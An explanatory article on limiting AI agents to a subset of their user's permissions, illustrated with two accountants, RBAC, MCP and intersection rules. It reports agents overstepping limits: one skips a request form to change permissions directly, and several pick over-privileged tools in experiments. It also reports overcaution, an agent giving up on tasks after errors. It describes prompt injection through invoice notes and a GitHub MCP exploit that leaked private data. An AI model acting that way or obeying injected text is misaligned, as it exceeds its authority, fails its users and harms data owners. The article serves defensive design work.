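# Per-user policies that give an AI agent fewer permissions than the person it works for

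## Permissions, roles and agents that act for a user

Ana and Ben are accountants at the same company, and the accounting system gives them the same permissions. Both may read invoices, draft entries for the ledger (the company's record of its transactions), post those entries so that they take effect, and reconcile. Reconciling means matching ledger entries to an outside record, such as a bank statement, and marking them settled. Each also uses an AI agent, a language model connected to software tools. The agent works through its user's account, so it could do whatever its user may do.

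A policy layer is software that sits between an agent and the systems the agent uses, and allows only some of the operations the user may perform. For Ana, it lets the agent only read invoices from closed periods (months whose books the company has finished), while for Ben it also lets the agent draft entries.

| Operation | Ana and Ben themselves | Ana's agent | Ben's agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read invoices | Yes | Closed periods only | Closed periods only |
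| Draft entries | Yes | No | Yes |
| Post entries | Yes | No | No |
| Reconcile | Yes | No | No |

The two right-hand columns show the effect of agent policies, one for each user. An agent's effective permissions are what it can do once the system has applied both the user's permissions and the agent policy. The policies don't change Ana's and Ben's own permissions. *CAGE-1* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI agents in companies, makes the same separation a basic requirement. Under the framework, a system has to identify the user, the authority the user has passed on and what the agent itself may do, and it cannot treat the user's access and the agent's as interchangeable.

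### How a system decides what a user may do

A permission is the right to perform one operation on one resource or class of resources. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) gives the example of permission to read, as opposed to permission to write. Its glossary defines an access control list (ACL) as a list of the "principals" that may have access to some object, where a principal is any entity that can hold rights. In later definitions, including one reproduced in the *access control list* glossary entry of NIST, the US standards institute, the list also states which operations each entity may perform. An ACL on the company's ledger might contain two lines, one giving accountants the right to read, draft, post and reconcile, and one giving auditors the right to read.

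"Accountants" in that list is a role. *Role-Based Access Control Models* (Sandhu, Coyne and colleagues, 1996) describes a role as a job function that ties a set of users to a set of permissions. When a third accountant joins, an administrator assigns one role and does not have to touch the permissions. Those permissions can be fine-grained. In one of the paper's examples, an accounting application with operations such as debit, credit and transfer, an administrator should be able to give a role the credit operation without the debit operation.

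Users exercise their roles in sessions. A session belongs to one user and activates some or all of that user's roles, and its permissions are the union of the permissions of the active roles:

permissions(*s*) = ⋃ { *p* : (*p*, *r*) ∈ *PA* }, taken over every role *r* active in session *s*

Here *PA* is the table that pairs permissions with roles. Suppose Ana wants to post an entry to the ledger. When she signs in, the system opens a session and activates her only role, Accountant. It looks through the permissions paired with that role for "post entries" on the ledger, finds it, and accepts the entry. A system that keeps an ACL on the ledger reaches the same answer by searching that list for Ana or one of her active roles and checking for permission to post. If the search finds nothing, a system built on default deny refuses the request.

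This check takes a session, an operation and a resource as inputs. It doesn't distinguish requests Ana typed from requests a language model wrote, so an agent working in her session has the same permissions she does.

In a role-based system, a user with several roles can leave a powerful one switched off until she needs it, which Sandhu and colleagues counted as a benefit of sessions. This does not help Ana much, because she has only one role, and a session without it could not even read an invoice. Letting her agent read but not reconcile requires dividing the permissions within that role.

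### Agents, tool calls and the Model Context Protocol

A language model without tools can only produce text. Granados (2026), writing for the Agentic AI Foundation, describes how such a model suggests a list of steps and the person carries them out, opening the calendar, finding the document and sending the email. With tools, the person no longer has to do each step. The user gives the agent a goal, and the model selects a tool and fills in its inputs. Ordinary software carries out the operation and adds the result to the text from which the model selects its next step. The loop repeats until the model produces a final answer or something stops it.

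Each request in the loop is a tool call, a structured message asking software to do a particular thing. Without some housekeeping fields, a call to read an invoice could look like this:

```json
{
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "read_invoice",
    "arguments": { "invoice_id": "INV-2207" }
  }
}
```

The format follows the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that agents use to find and call tools. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, introduced it in 2024. A client inside the user's application connects to a program called an MCP server, which offers the tools. The client requests a list of the tools, with their names, descriptions and accepted inputs. When the model selects a tool, the client sends the call to the server and returns the result to the model. In practice, more parties are often involved. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026)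 notes that a deployment is not a simple two-party interaction between a user and an application, and that its authorisation relationships may cross organisational boundaries.

The standard is widely used, by its maintainers' count. When they announced its July 2026 version, they put downloads of its main software kits at close to half a billion a month (Model Context Protocol, 2026), though the number of installations or users is much lower. That version also removed sessions from the protocol, so each request is now independent of the others. The accounting system may well still keep its own session for Ana.

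MCP makes a tool available to an agent, and authorisation determines whether a given person's agent may use it, and on what. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of the field, makes this distinction between what an agent can invoke and what it is allowed to do. The protocol leaves much of the authorisation to whoever builds the server. Support for MCP's authorisation scheme is optional, according to Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026). But the MCP specification's page on tools requires servers to implement proper access controls, and it permits a server to shorten the tool list according to the rights that come with the request.

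Shortening the list helps, because the model will not normally select the reconciling tool if the server leaves it out of the list it returns to Ana's agent. But both agents need `read_invoice`, and some uses of it are forbidden for both of them. A call to read invoice INV-2207 should succeed if the invoice belongs to August, whose books are closed, but fail if it belongs to the current month. So the policy layer has to check which invoice the call would open, not just the name of the tool.

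Leaving a tool off a list is also different from refusing an operation. In Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn't give an AI agent unlimited authority*, Vivek Vuppala, who builds AI products for companies, describes a test of his team's assistant, whose job was to file requests for access. A tester mentioned that the owner of a dashboard was away and the deadline was the next day. Within seconds, the agent skipped the request form and tried to change the permissions directly. Nobody had attacked it or told it to do so. This is one practitioner's anecdote, but it shows how an agent can try an operation outside its job while pursuing the goal it was given.

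### Three ways to give an agent rights

The simplest arrangement is to let the agent use all of the user's rights. *Delegation Rights* (2026), a paper on the law and economics of agents on online platforms, calls such agents account-level proxies. They read, compare, fill in forms and draft messages inside the user's account, but have no independent right to be there. *A Gateway Architecture for Enterprise MCP Authentication* (2026) has a matching rule that an agent working with a user present inherits the user's role and never exceeds it. If Ana cannot open the payroll, neither can her agent. This is the only limit, so both agents could reconcile. The systems an agent uses often cannot detect that an agent is involved, because agents commonly impersonate their users, for instance by operating a web browser in the user's name (*Identity Management for Agentic AI*, 2025).

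Another option is to give the agent its own account with fixed rights. Sandhu and colleagues allowed for this in 1996, when they noted that the concept of a user could be extended to include "intelligent autonomous agents such as robots". A separate account suits work that runs with nobody signed in, such as a nightly import of invoices. Companies usually use a service account, which is an account that belongs to a program. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) criticizes this practice because service accounts tend to have long-lived credentials and standing permissions that nobody reviews. It argues that an agent makes this worse because it chooses its actions at run time from inputs its developer never saw, and can hand work on to other agents. A simpler drawback is that the agent can do the same things for Ana, Ben and any colleague with access to it, whatever their own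 rights are.

The remaining arrangement gives the agent only some of the user's rights. ServiceNow, a maker of workplace software, offers both this and the fixed account, and its *ACLs, role masking, and user identities in AI Agent Studio* (2026) explains the choice. An agent can run as an "AI user", a predefined identity with its own roles, or as a "dynamic user", which takes its roles from whoever invoked it. For a dynamic user, the administrator can add a role mask, which is a list of roles the agent may use. The agent then has only the invoking user's roles that are on the list. The product also has ACLs for agents, but these control who may start an agent, not what it does afterwards. According to ServiceNow's documentation, people often confuse these ACLs with role masks.

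Role masking would not quite produce the table above. It works on whole roles, so it either allows everything in the Accountant role or blocks all of it. The list of roles also belongs to the agent, so Ana and Ben would get identical results from the same agent. The company could solve both problems by splitting the role into smaller ones and setting up a separate agent for each accountant, but it would then have more roles and agents to maintain.

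A per-user agent policy is a finer version of this third arrangement, set separately for each user and applied to single operations. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a survey of permission systems for agents, separates such user-level policies from product-level ones, which apply to everybody who uses a product. One example of a product-level policy in the survey stops an agent from sending passport details to any website other than a recognised airline's. The survey argues that the correct permissions depend on the user and the context, so one rule for all customers cannot account for those differences, though it may suit most people. The authority Ana gives her agent is close to what Zhou and Zhang call a grant, which is a part of the user's authority passed to an agent under stated conditions and within the organisation's policy. Their grant covers a task, whereas an agent policy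 stays in place from one task to the next. The agent's permissions are the intersection of the user's permissions and the agent policy, so it may do only what both allow. Enforcing this requires some way to tell the agent's requests from Ana's own, usually an identity token.

### Least privilege, the confused deputy and prompt injection

One argument for narrowing an agent's rights is the principle of least privilege. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote in their 1975 paper that every program and every user should operate with the smallest set of privileges needed to complete the job. An agent that answers questions about last year's invoices needs permission to read them, but not to post or reconcile anything. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) acknowledges that systems rarely achieve this in practice. It also cites a test of 11 agents across 544 scenarios, in which 6 of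 the agents chose a tool with more privilege than the task required in over 30 per cent of cases. If agents behave this way in ordinary use, a company cannot rely on them to choose the less privileged tool.

A confused deputy is a program that has legitimate rights and is led to use them on behalf of someone who lacks them. The name comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Users could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the operating system let it write to any file in that directory, including the company's billing records. One user named the billing file as the destination for his debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had the right to make it, and the billing information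 was lost.

No component had broken a rule. Hardy attributed the fault to the compiler having two sources of authority, the user who ran it and its own licence, and no way to keep them apart. A shared agent with its own account can fail in the same way. For example, a sales clerk who isn't allowed to see the ledger might ask the company's bookkeeping agent for a competitor's unpaid invoices, and the agent would provide them using its own permissions. The *Gateway Architecture* paper guards against this by having the gateway check, before a tool runs under a service account, that the user who triggered it has the right to act through that account.

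Prompt injection means placing text in material an agent reads so that the agent follows it as an instruction. A supplier might write in the notes field of an invoice that all its open items are paid and should be marked settled. Ben's agent reads the invoice and tries to reconcile them. The supplier has made the agent a confused deputy by sending an invoice, without ever having access to the agent. Conventional programs keep their control logic separate from the data they process, but an agent, as Zhou and Zhang explain, works from language that mixes instructions with outside material. They hold that a document may supply facts for a decision without gaining any authority over it. The model may not keep to that distinction, so something outside the model has to refuse forbidden calls. In Biometric Update, Vuppala advises that the receiving system should refuse a forbidden call in the same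 way whether a deadline, a misleading document or the agent's own reasoning prompted it.

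## Reasons to give an agent less access than its user

A permission that is safe for a user may be unsafe for her agent. When a company allows Ana, an accountant, to reconcile accounts, it expects her to use judgement about when to do so, to work at a person's pace and to answer for her mistakes. Its list of permissions doesn't include these expectations, and an agent differs from Ana in all three respects.

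The argument for giving an agent less access than its user is stronger for reconciling a ledger than for reading an invoice. Reading takes little judgement and doesn't change the ledger. Reconciling takes more judgement, and an entry wrongly marked as settled could hide an unpaid bill for months.

### Judgement

Many users hold far more permissions than they use. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites one vendor's analysis of cloud systems, in which identities used only 1 per cent of their permissions. AuthZed's *Agent authorization*, a guide from a company that sells permissions software, says companies get by with broad permissions for people because organisational norms and common sense also limit what people do. An agent lacks that context. If a user tells it to clear her schedule for a week of focused work, it might cancel all her customer meetings, which her permissions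 allow but she did not want.

Some security leaders at large organisations agree. In Help Net Security's *Immuta CISO predicts critical AI incidents at major enterprises within 18 months*, Michael Scott, the security chief of the data company Immuta, argues that agents should be treated as lower-trust identities that do not receive all of a user's privileges, because they find ways to do a task that nobody anticipated when granting the permissions. Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, told a conference in October 2026, "I would not want to give an agent my privileges or roles" (MeriTalk, 2026). He thought current models were too immature for that, except at agencies with strong risk management and network defences, and he included his own agency among them.

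These are opinions, but there is also experimental evidence. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested 11 agents in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, the study cited in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege*. In each of 544 simulated scenarios, an agent has a task and six tools, any one of which can complete it. Three are standard tools, and three have more authority than the task needs. In one scenario, the agent has to change an employee's manager. The standard tools go through the personnel system, with its checks and notifications, while one of the tools with excess authority writes directly to the employee database.

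The agent has up to five turns. Along the way, the standard tools return temporary errors, such as a lost connection, that have nothing to do with permissions. Choosing a high-privilege tool *t*ₕ at step *i* counts as over-privileged if

∃ *t*ₗ ∈ *U*ᵢ such that *p*(*t*ₗ) < *p*(*t*ₕ)

where *p* is a tool's privilege level and *U*ᵢ is the set of tools that would suffice and that the agent has not yet ruled out. In practice, this means using a risky tool before trying all three standard ones.

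Six agents did this in more than 30 per cent of scenarios, including two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 did it in less than 10 per cent. Errors made it more common. GPT-5.2 started with a risky tool in only 5 scenarios, but switched to one in 13 scenarios after trying one standard tool and in 35 after trying two.

In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (October 2026), Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues repeated all the scenarios with eight models, seven of which Yang and colleagues had also tested. The table gives percentages of scenarios for those seven models when no warning about privilege was added.

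| Model | Over-privileged choice, Yang and colleagues | Over-privileged choice, Parkinson and colleagues | Risky tool at any point, Parkinson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 64.9 | 56.6 | 70.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.9 | 12.9 | 12.9 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 33.3 | 38.4 | 77.2 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 31.8 | 18.6 | 62.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 21.0 | 18.0 | 87.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.7 | 5.7 | 16.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6 | 1.5 | 7.9 |

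The rates for Llama and DeepSeek differ a good deal between the two runs, which used different tool orders, software and hosting, so the exact figures deserve little weight. The last column is higher for most models because the main measure doesn't count agents that try each standard tool once and then use a risky one. Those agents still had a safer option, because every standard tool would have worked on a second call.

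In some models, tool errors caused most of the risky tool use. Qwen3-8B used a risky tool in 8.1 per cent of scenarios when every tool worked the first time. An accounting system that times out at the end of the month could plausibly lead an agent to use a broader tool if it has access to one.

The experiments support the premise about judgement for many models, though results varied widely between models. Neither team ran the scenarios with people, so the experiments don't show that people would do better. The tools were also simulated, and newer models may behave differently.

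Ordinary safety training did not reliably close the gap, though better training might. Yang and colleagues tested two small models before and after training them to refuse harmful requests. One of them, Qwen2.5-7B, became much safer on a standard test of harmful behaviour, but its rate of over-privileged choices rose from 50.4 to 60.7 per cent. Training aimed at privilege worked better, but Qwen3-8B still made over-privileged choices 27 per cent of the time.

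Parkinson and colleagues tried a simpler remedy, labelling each tool with its privilege level and telling the agent to prefer the lowest. Over-privileged choices by Qwen3.5-397B fell from 38.4 to 2.9 per cent, but it still used a risky tool at some point in 39.3 per cent of scenarios. They concluded that labels complement enforcement outside the model but cannot replace it. In these scenarios, a policy that withheld the three risky tools would have prevented every such choice and still let the agent finish the task.

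### Speed

An agent can carry out thousands of actions in minutes, as Oso's *Setting Permissions for AI Agents* (2025) points out. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, argues that access frameworks designed for people do not fully account for agents' scale, speed and behaviour. For example, a person may notice a mistake only after the agent has repeated it many times. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) notes that human intervention may come too late when agents run on their own.

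Having a person approve every step would slow the agent down, and organisations disagree about whether it is practical. At the conference where Rojas spoke, an official from US Customs and Border Protection insisted that a human must always be involved. Rojas doubted that agencies had enough staff for this and preferred to restrict agents' privileges and monitor them continuously.

Agents can also weaken rules that require two people to agree. *AI Security Priorities* warns that having one agent take an action and another review it provides a weaker guarantee than using two people. In accounting, a second person often has to approve what the first prepares. Ben's agent can draft an entry but only Ben can post it, which keeps at least one person in the process.

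Speed alone is a weaker reason to remove a permission than poor judgement. Conventional scripts are fast too, and an hourly cap on operations would deal with much of the problem. The difference matters most when an operation is hard to undo. Ben can delete a hundred bad drafts before any of them takes effect, but he can't take back a file the agent has sent to a stranger. For this reason, *Towards Elastic Least Privilege* recommends banning an operation outright, or requiring approval for each use, where misuse would be irreversible.

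Late intervention is dangerous, but that does not show that a standing policy will work. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies* compared approval of each action, automated review by a model, and policies that users wrote themselves. The results challenged the expectation that standing policies would give people stronger control. This counts against relying on users to write good policies, but is less relevant to limits that an administrator writes.

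### Accountability

Ana would risk her career by falsifying a reconciliation, but an agent "has no fear of audit", as *Towards Elastic Least Privilege* puts it. The paper is referring to older schemes that gave employees a budget for risky access. Their designers expected people to use it carefully, because running out quickly made an audit more likely. An agent has no such motive, so a system has to enforce the budget.

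Ana's employer can still hold her responsible for work she hands to an agent, which gives her a reason to check it, but she can only check what she knows about. Scott describes an employee who makes a legitimate request to an agent, which then brings in a second agent or an outside tool. The employee may not know which systems were accessed, and the log may show only that a service account read some sensitive data. In its July 2026 security advice, Microsoft adds that investigations stall if a company never settled whether the agent was acting under its own identity or the user's.

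Accountability therefore depends partly on keeping records, which a narrower policy does not do. But if the policy reliably prevents Ana's agent from reconciling, she only has to answer for the reconciliations she makes herself.

### A survey of incident rates

Survey evidence suggests that narrower access reduces security incidents. According to widely repeated figures from Teleport's *The 2026 Infrastructure Identity Survey* (2026), 76 per cent of organisations with over-privileged AI systems had a security incident involving AI, compared with 17 per cent of those that gave AI only the access it needed. Teleport, which sells software for controlling access, commissioned a market research firm to interview 205 security leaders by telephone in December 2025.

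The survey shows a correlation, but it is weak evidence that excessive access causes incidents. Respondents judged both their own access controls and whether they had suffered an incident, so those who reported an incident may have been quicker to call their access excessive. Other differences between organisations could also contribute. The incident rate was 84 per cent in financial services and 40 per cent in retail, and Teleport suggested that the leading industries were further along in adopting AI. InfoQ's *Teleport Report Finds Over-Privileged AI Systems Linked to Fourfold Rise* (2026) noted that the report does not explain why organisations that felt confident about their AI had more than twice the incident rate of the others.

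"Incident" seems to include suspected incidents, because the rates for confident and less confident organisations average out to 59 per cent. In the whole sample, 35 per cent of organisations had a confirmed incident and a further 24 per cent suspected one, which adds up to the same figure. The percentages count organisations rather than incidents, so they cannot support the claim in Teleport's press release of 4.5 times as many incidents.

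The survey does not report the sizes of the two groups, but for 76 and 17 per cent to average 59, the over-privileged group would have to be about 71 per cent of the sample. That is close to the 70 per cent who said their AI had more access than a person in the same job would get. If these are the same organisations, the survey compared AI that had more access than a person with AI that had the same or less, and an agent with exactly Ana's rights would belong to the group with fewer incidents. NHI Mgmt Group, which offers training in managing machine identities, prints the figures alongside its case for limiting agents to part of their user's rights, but the survey did not test that limit.

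### Giving the agent exactly the user's access

The software developer Ayende Rahien argues in *AI Agents Security* that an agent should have exactly the same rights as its user. He would treat the agent as an untrusted outsider, even if the company built it, and let it act only through the same checked operations as the user. In an online shop, a customer's agent could read that customer's invoices and add items to the basket. Rahien writes that the agent cannot cause any damage that the user could not also cause.

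Oso, which sells authorisation software, prefers tying an agent's access to its user's over using a shared service account, partly because the agent loses access as soon as its user does and the company using the agent has no second set of rules to write and maintain. But in many cases Oso recommends giving the agent less access than its user, for example by keeping a revenue dashboard away from an agent that only writes sales emails.

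A reader replied to Rahien that an agent may do damage that its user could do but never would. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) demonstrates how this can happen on GitHub, a site where programmers store code in repositories. Two researchers set up an account with a public repository containing a simple game, and several private ones. They connected an agent to the account through GitHub's MCP server, then posted an "issue", a kind of bug report that anyone can add to a public repository, with instructions for the agent hidden in it.

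The user only had to ask the agent to look at the open issues. The agent read the planted issue, followed its instructions, and copied information from the private repositories, including the user's salary and plans to move abroad, into a public proposed change to the game. The researchers used their own repositories, so there was no real victim. The model was Claude Opus 4, a leading model at the time. The application asks the user to confirm each tool call by default, but the researchers noted that many users switch this off.

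heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains that the agent could reach the private information because the server works on the user's account. The attack did not depend on a bug in the server. The user was entitled to read the private repositories and publish in the public one, so a rule that the agent may never exceed its user's permissions would have allowed every step. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege* calculates that, with a common type of access token, the agent could use about 40 tools, 16 of them able to write, in every repository the user could reach. Summarising the issues required only two read-only tools in one repository, and a token limited to that access would have prevented the attack.

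Rahien answered his reader by separating risks to the user from risks to the system. If a fraudster persuades a bank's customer to buy gift cards, the customer suffers, but the bank's other accounts are safe. A fraudster who persuades a bank clerk can do far more harm. Rahien's position therefore suits a shop or bank whose customers can affect only their own affairs, although they may still want protection, but it does not suit Ana, whose rights cover the whole company's ledger. The reader had raised the same worry about agents working for bank representatives and personnel departments, and Rahien does not resolve it in his post.

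### Agents that outlast their users' jobs

AuthZed also objects to full inheritance, but it sees a problem with lending an agent even part of a user's rights, because the agent's access then depends on one person's position. If that person changes roles or leaves, a customer service process that had been running for months could stop because its agent can no longer open the files it needs. AuthZed compares this to early Google employees who ran important systems on their desktop computers, which caused failures when they went on holiday. It proposes giving such agents their own identities.

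When an agent does work that belongs to the company, there is good reason not to give it an employee's permissions, because these can change for reasons unrelated to the work. A nightly import of invoices should continue when that employee goes on leave, and its permissions should not grow if she is promoted. Microsoft likewise advises giving each agent its own identity, a named owner and roles based on small tasks. The agent still needs narrow permissions, and AuthZed concedes that many products do not support them. For instance, a company may be able to give an agent access to a code repository but not restrict it to one folder.

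The same dependence is useful for Ana's personal assistant, because if she moves to the sales department, her agent should lose access to the ledger when she does. In its final recommendations, AuthZed considers separate identities with tight permissions the strongest option for security, but calls a reduced version of the user's permissions the best balance when accountability is the priority.

### The cost of tight limits

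A limit that prevents an attack can also prevent useful work. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege* considers what happens when the GitHub user next asks the agent to fix a program that will not build. With the read-only token that would have stopped the attack, the agent cannot make the fix, and the task after that may need a different repository. Invariant Labs, which sold a product for enforcing more flexible rules, also complained that tokens are too rigid. It proposed letting an agent use any one repository per session, so that the agent could do its work but not copy private code somewhere public.

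The experiments with tool choice show that caution can keep an agent from finishing most of its tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate of over-privileged choices, but in the repeat by Parkinson and colleagues it completed only 19.9 per cent of the tasks. It usually tried each standard tool once, received three errors and stopped, often explaining that it had deliberately avoided the more powerful tools. This caution came from the model itself, not from an enforced limit. An instruction to use minimal privileges and retry at the same level raised completion to 32 per cent, so an agent can behave more safely and also finish more tasks.

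A fixed limit is less of a hindrance when the work is predictable. Ana's agent answers questions about closed periods, and if she needs to reconcile, she can do it herself in the accounting system, though this is somewhat less convenient. A fixed limit is harder on a programmer who gives an agent a different job every hour, because almost any fixed set of permissions will allow too much for some jobs and too little for others. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study based on interviews and a survey of software practitioners, found that their permission decisions depend on the task, its risk and the surroundings. It recommends boundaries that stay in place when an agent changes its plan, without constant interruptions for the user. Permissions that change with each task suit work as varied as the programmer's better than a standing policy does.

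## How a user's permissions and the agent's policy combine

A standing policy for predictable work like Ana's takes effect through a single rule. For a user *u*, the agent's effective permissions are

*E*(*u*) = *U*(*u*) ∩ *P*(*u*) ∩ *C*

Here *U*(*u*) is the set of permissions the user holds, *P*(*u*) is the agent policy for that user, and *C* is the organisation's ceiling, the most that any user may allow an agent to do. The symbol ∩ means intersection, so *E*(*u*) contains only the permissions that appear in all three sets.

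The policy layer can check each tool call as the agent makes it, without working out the agent's full set of permissions in advance. It identifies the permission the call needs, looks for it in each set being combined, and refuses the call if any lookup fails.

*Delegated access for AI agents* (2026), an article by WorkOS, which sells sign-in and authorisation software, describes a version with two sets, the user's current permissions and the agent's configured role, and calls it the "intersection rule". In its example, the agent's role covers reading tickets, updating tickets and reading customer data. The user may read tickets, delete records, export data and administer the system. The agent can only read tickets, because that is the only permission in both sets. In this version the agent's role is the same for every user, whereas *P*(*u*) can differ between users.

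### Ana's and Ben's agents as sets

Reading invoices has to count as two permissions here, because the agent policies treat closed and open periods differently. Suppose the company bars every agent from posting and reconciling, but lets agents in the payroll department read payroll records. The sets are then:

```
U(Ana) = U(Ben) = {read closed, read open, draft, post, reconcile}
C               = {read closed, read open, draft, read payroll}

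P(Ana) = {read closed}
E(Ana) = {read closed}

P(Ben) = {read closed, draft}
E(Ben) = {read closed, draft}
```

Suppose an administrator copies a line from a payroll clerk's policy into Ana's by mistake, so that *P*(Ana) = {read closed, read payroll}. The ceiling allows the new permission, but Ana doesn't hold it, so *E*(Ana) is still {read closed}. Adding "reconcile" to Ben's policy also has no effect, because the ceiling doesn't allow it.

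Amazon's cloud service, AWS, has a feature that works the same way. In a more extreme example from its manual, in *Permissions boundaries for IAM entities*, an administrator limits a user named Shirley to three services, then gives her a single permission, to create new users. That permission is outside the limit, and the limit itself grants no permissions, so Shirley cannot do anything.

The payroll line in Ana's policy still carries a small risk. If Ana later takes on payroll work and gains access to the records, her agent will gain access at the same moment, without anyone deciding that it should. A policy editor could prevent this by warning about any listed permission that the user doesn't currently hold.

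### What follows from the rule

Everything in an intersection belongs to each of its sets, so *E*(*u*) ⊆ *U*(*u*). Even a carelessly written policy therefore cannot give Ana's agent a right that Ana lacks, though it can still give the agent too many of her rights.

Further limits work the same way. If the company adds a layer *L*, the agent's permissions become *E*(*u*) ∩ *L*, which is either the same set as *E*(*u*) or a smaller one. Changing the order of the layers or applying one twice does not change the result. Two teams can therefore add limits without consulting each other, and neither can widen what the other allowed, though their combined limits may leave the agent unable to do its job. Removing a layer can widen access, but only as far as the remaining layers permit.

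When Ana loses a permission, it disappears from *U*(Ana), and so from *E*(Ana), without anyone editing the agent policy. This only works if the policy layer uses her current permissions. If it computes *E*(Ana) at nine and keeps the result until five, her agent can keep using a permission she lost at ten. WorkOS recommends checking the user's permissions at every tool call for this reason. In its own worked example, however, the loss takes effect when the agent next requests a credential, so the agent could keep using the permission while the old credential remains valid.

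When Ana gains a permission, her agent gains it only if the policy and the ceiling both include it, which depends on how they are written.

### Allowed operations and forbidden operations

An administrator can write a policy as an allow list, which names what the agent may do, or as a deny list, which names what it may not. Ana's policy is *A* = {read closed} as an allow list and *D* = {read open, draft, post, reconcile} as a deny list. Today the two are equivalent because both let her agent read only closed invoices.

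Suppose the company then adds a permission to the Accountant role, "write off debt", which means recording that a customer will never pay. Call it *w*. Neither list mentions it, because it did not exist when the administrator wrote them. Leaving the ceiling aside for the moment, the agent's permissions become:

```
Allow list:  (U ∪ {w}) ∩ A  =  {read closed}
Deny list:   (U ∪ {w}) \ D  =  {read closed, write off debt}
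```

The symbol \ means "without". With the deny list, the change meant only for the accountants also gives Ana's agent a serious power. Both versions follow the rule that an agent may never have more permissions than its user, so that rule doesn't protect the company here. A ceiling written as an allow list would protect it, because *w* would be missing from *C*.

Omissions are also easier to notice in an allow list than in a deny list. If an allow list leaves out a permission the agent needs, the agent fails at some task and its user complains. An omission from a deny list doesn't stop anything from working, so the company may learn about it only when an agent writes off a debt. But an allow list takes more upkeep, because somebody has to extend it whenever the agent should have a new permission.

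An allow list loses much of its advantage if its entries are too broad. The limit on Shirley's account uses the entry `s3:*`, which covers every operation in S3, Amazon's file storage service, including any that Amazon adds later. If an allow list for Ana's agent contained "every operation on the ledger", the agent could write off debts, just as it could under the deny list.

### Default deny, and why a deny rule overrides an allow rule

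An allow list depends on default deny. AWS's *The difference between explicit and implicit denies* distinguishes two kinds of refusal. An implicit deny occurs when no rule covers the request, and an explicit deny occurs when some rule forbids it. If one rule allows a request and another forbids it, the system refuses. For a request *q*, a set of rules therefore gives this result:

allowed(*q*) = (some rule allows *q*) and not (some rule denies *q*)

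With no rules at all, the first half is false and the answer is no.

Giving deny rules priority keeps a ban in force whatever other rules people write, and in whatever order. This matters because allow rules accumulate. Within a single layer, they permit everything that at least one of them allows. Suppose the finance director forbids agents to reconcile, and a year later a team leader who has never seen that rule allows the team's agents "all ledger operations". If allow rules had priority, the team leader would accidentally cancel the director's ban, and the director could rely on a ban only after reading every other rule in the system. If the newest rule had priority, the result would depend on which rule was written last.

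An administrator has to know whether the policy she is adding grants permissions or limits them. AWS's *Policy evaluation logic* gives an example of each. A policy attached to a user and a policy attached to a file store both grant permissions, and within one account the user gets the union of the two. The policy that limits Shirley grants nothing itself, so she gets only the intersection of that policy and what her other policies grant. Allow rules can add to what a user may do only if they are in a granting policy, but deny rules take access away in either kind.

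No other rule can make an exception to a deny rule, so if the director later wants a single agent to reconcile petty cash, she has to change that rule itself. A deny rule can also block more than its author intended. AWS lets an administrator deny an operation to everyone except certain named users, but warns that this form also blocks the named users if their accounts have a permissions boundary. It therefore recommends writing the condition differently.

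Forbidding by group is even less reliable when the information about groups is spread over many computers. *A Calculus for Access Control in Distributed Systems* (Abadi, Burrows and colleagues, 1993) considers a rule that admits the members of one group except those who belong to another, such as accountants except trainees. An accountant can prove with a certificate that she is an accountant, but nobody can easily prove that she isn't a trainee, and a trainee has no reason to say so. Under the paper's definition, the system still admits a trainee who can show that she belongs to the larger group by some other route. The role models of Sandhu and colleagues allow only positive permissions and use a separate set of constraints for anything that must not happen.

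### Role masking in ServiceNow

ServiceNow's *Role masking in Now Assist AI agents* (2026) describes role masks, which are lists of the roles an agent may use. They apply the intersection rule to roles instead of single permissions, so the agent gets only the roles that are on the list and that the user also holds.

An agentic workflow can invoke an agent, which can invoke tools. Workflows, agents and skills (one kind of tool) can each have a mask. The system alternates between applying these masks and checking the ACLs, which control who may start each component. The table shows this process for a supervisor who holds three roles, Accountant, Auditor and Payroll Clerk, and starts a workflow in which every component has a mask.

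| Step | What the system does | Roles that remain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Checks the workflow's ACL against the roles in the supervisor's session | Accountant, Auditor, Payroll Clerk |
| 2 | Applies the workflow's mask (Accountant, Auditor) | Accountant, Auditor |
| 3 | Checks the agent's ACL against the remaining roles | Accountant, Auditor |
| 4 | Applies the agent's mask (Auditor, Payroll Clerk) | Auditor |
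| 5 | Checks the tool's ACL, if it has one, against the remaining roles | Auditor |
| 6 | Applies the skill's mask (Accountant, Auditor) | Auditor |

The agent's mask includes Payroll Clerk, but the workflow's mask has already removed that role and no later step can restore it. The same is true of Accountant at step 6.

The order of the steps matters because each ACL check considers only the roles that earlier masks have left in place. The masks alone would give the same result in any order. If the agent's ACL required Payroll Clerk, step 3 would fail even though the supervisor holds that role. A mask that removes too many roles can therefore stop a workflow halfway through. ServiceNow notes that the administrator can see which ACL or mask caused the failure.

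Administrators cannot configure a mask for an agent that runs as an "AI user", which has its own roles instead of the invoking user's. ServiceNow acknowledges that this mode can give the agent elevated access. Victor Chen, who works for ServiceNow, recommends it for agents that need greater or different permissions than the person invoking them.

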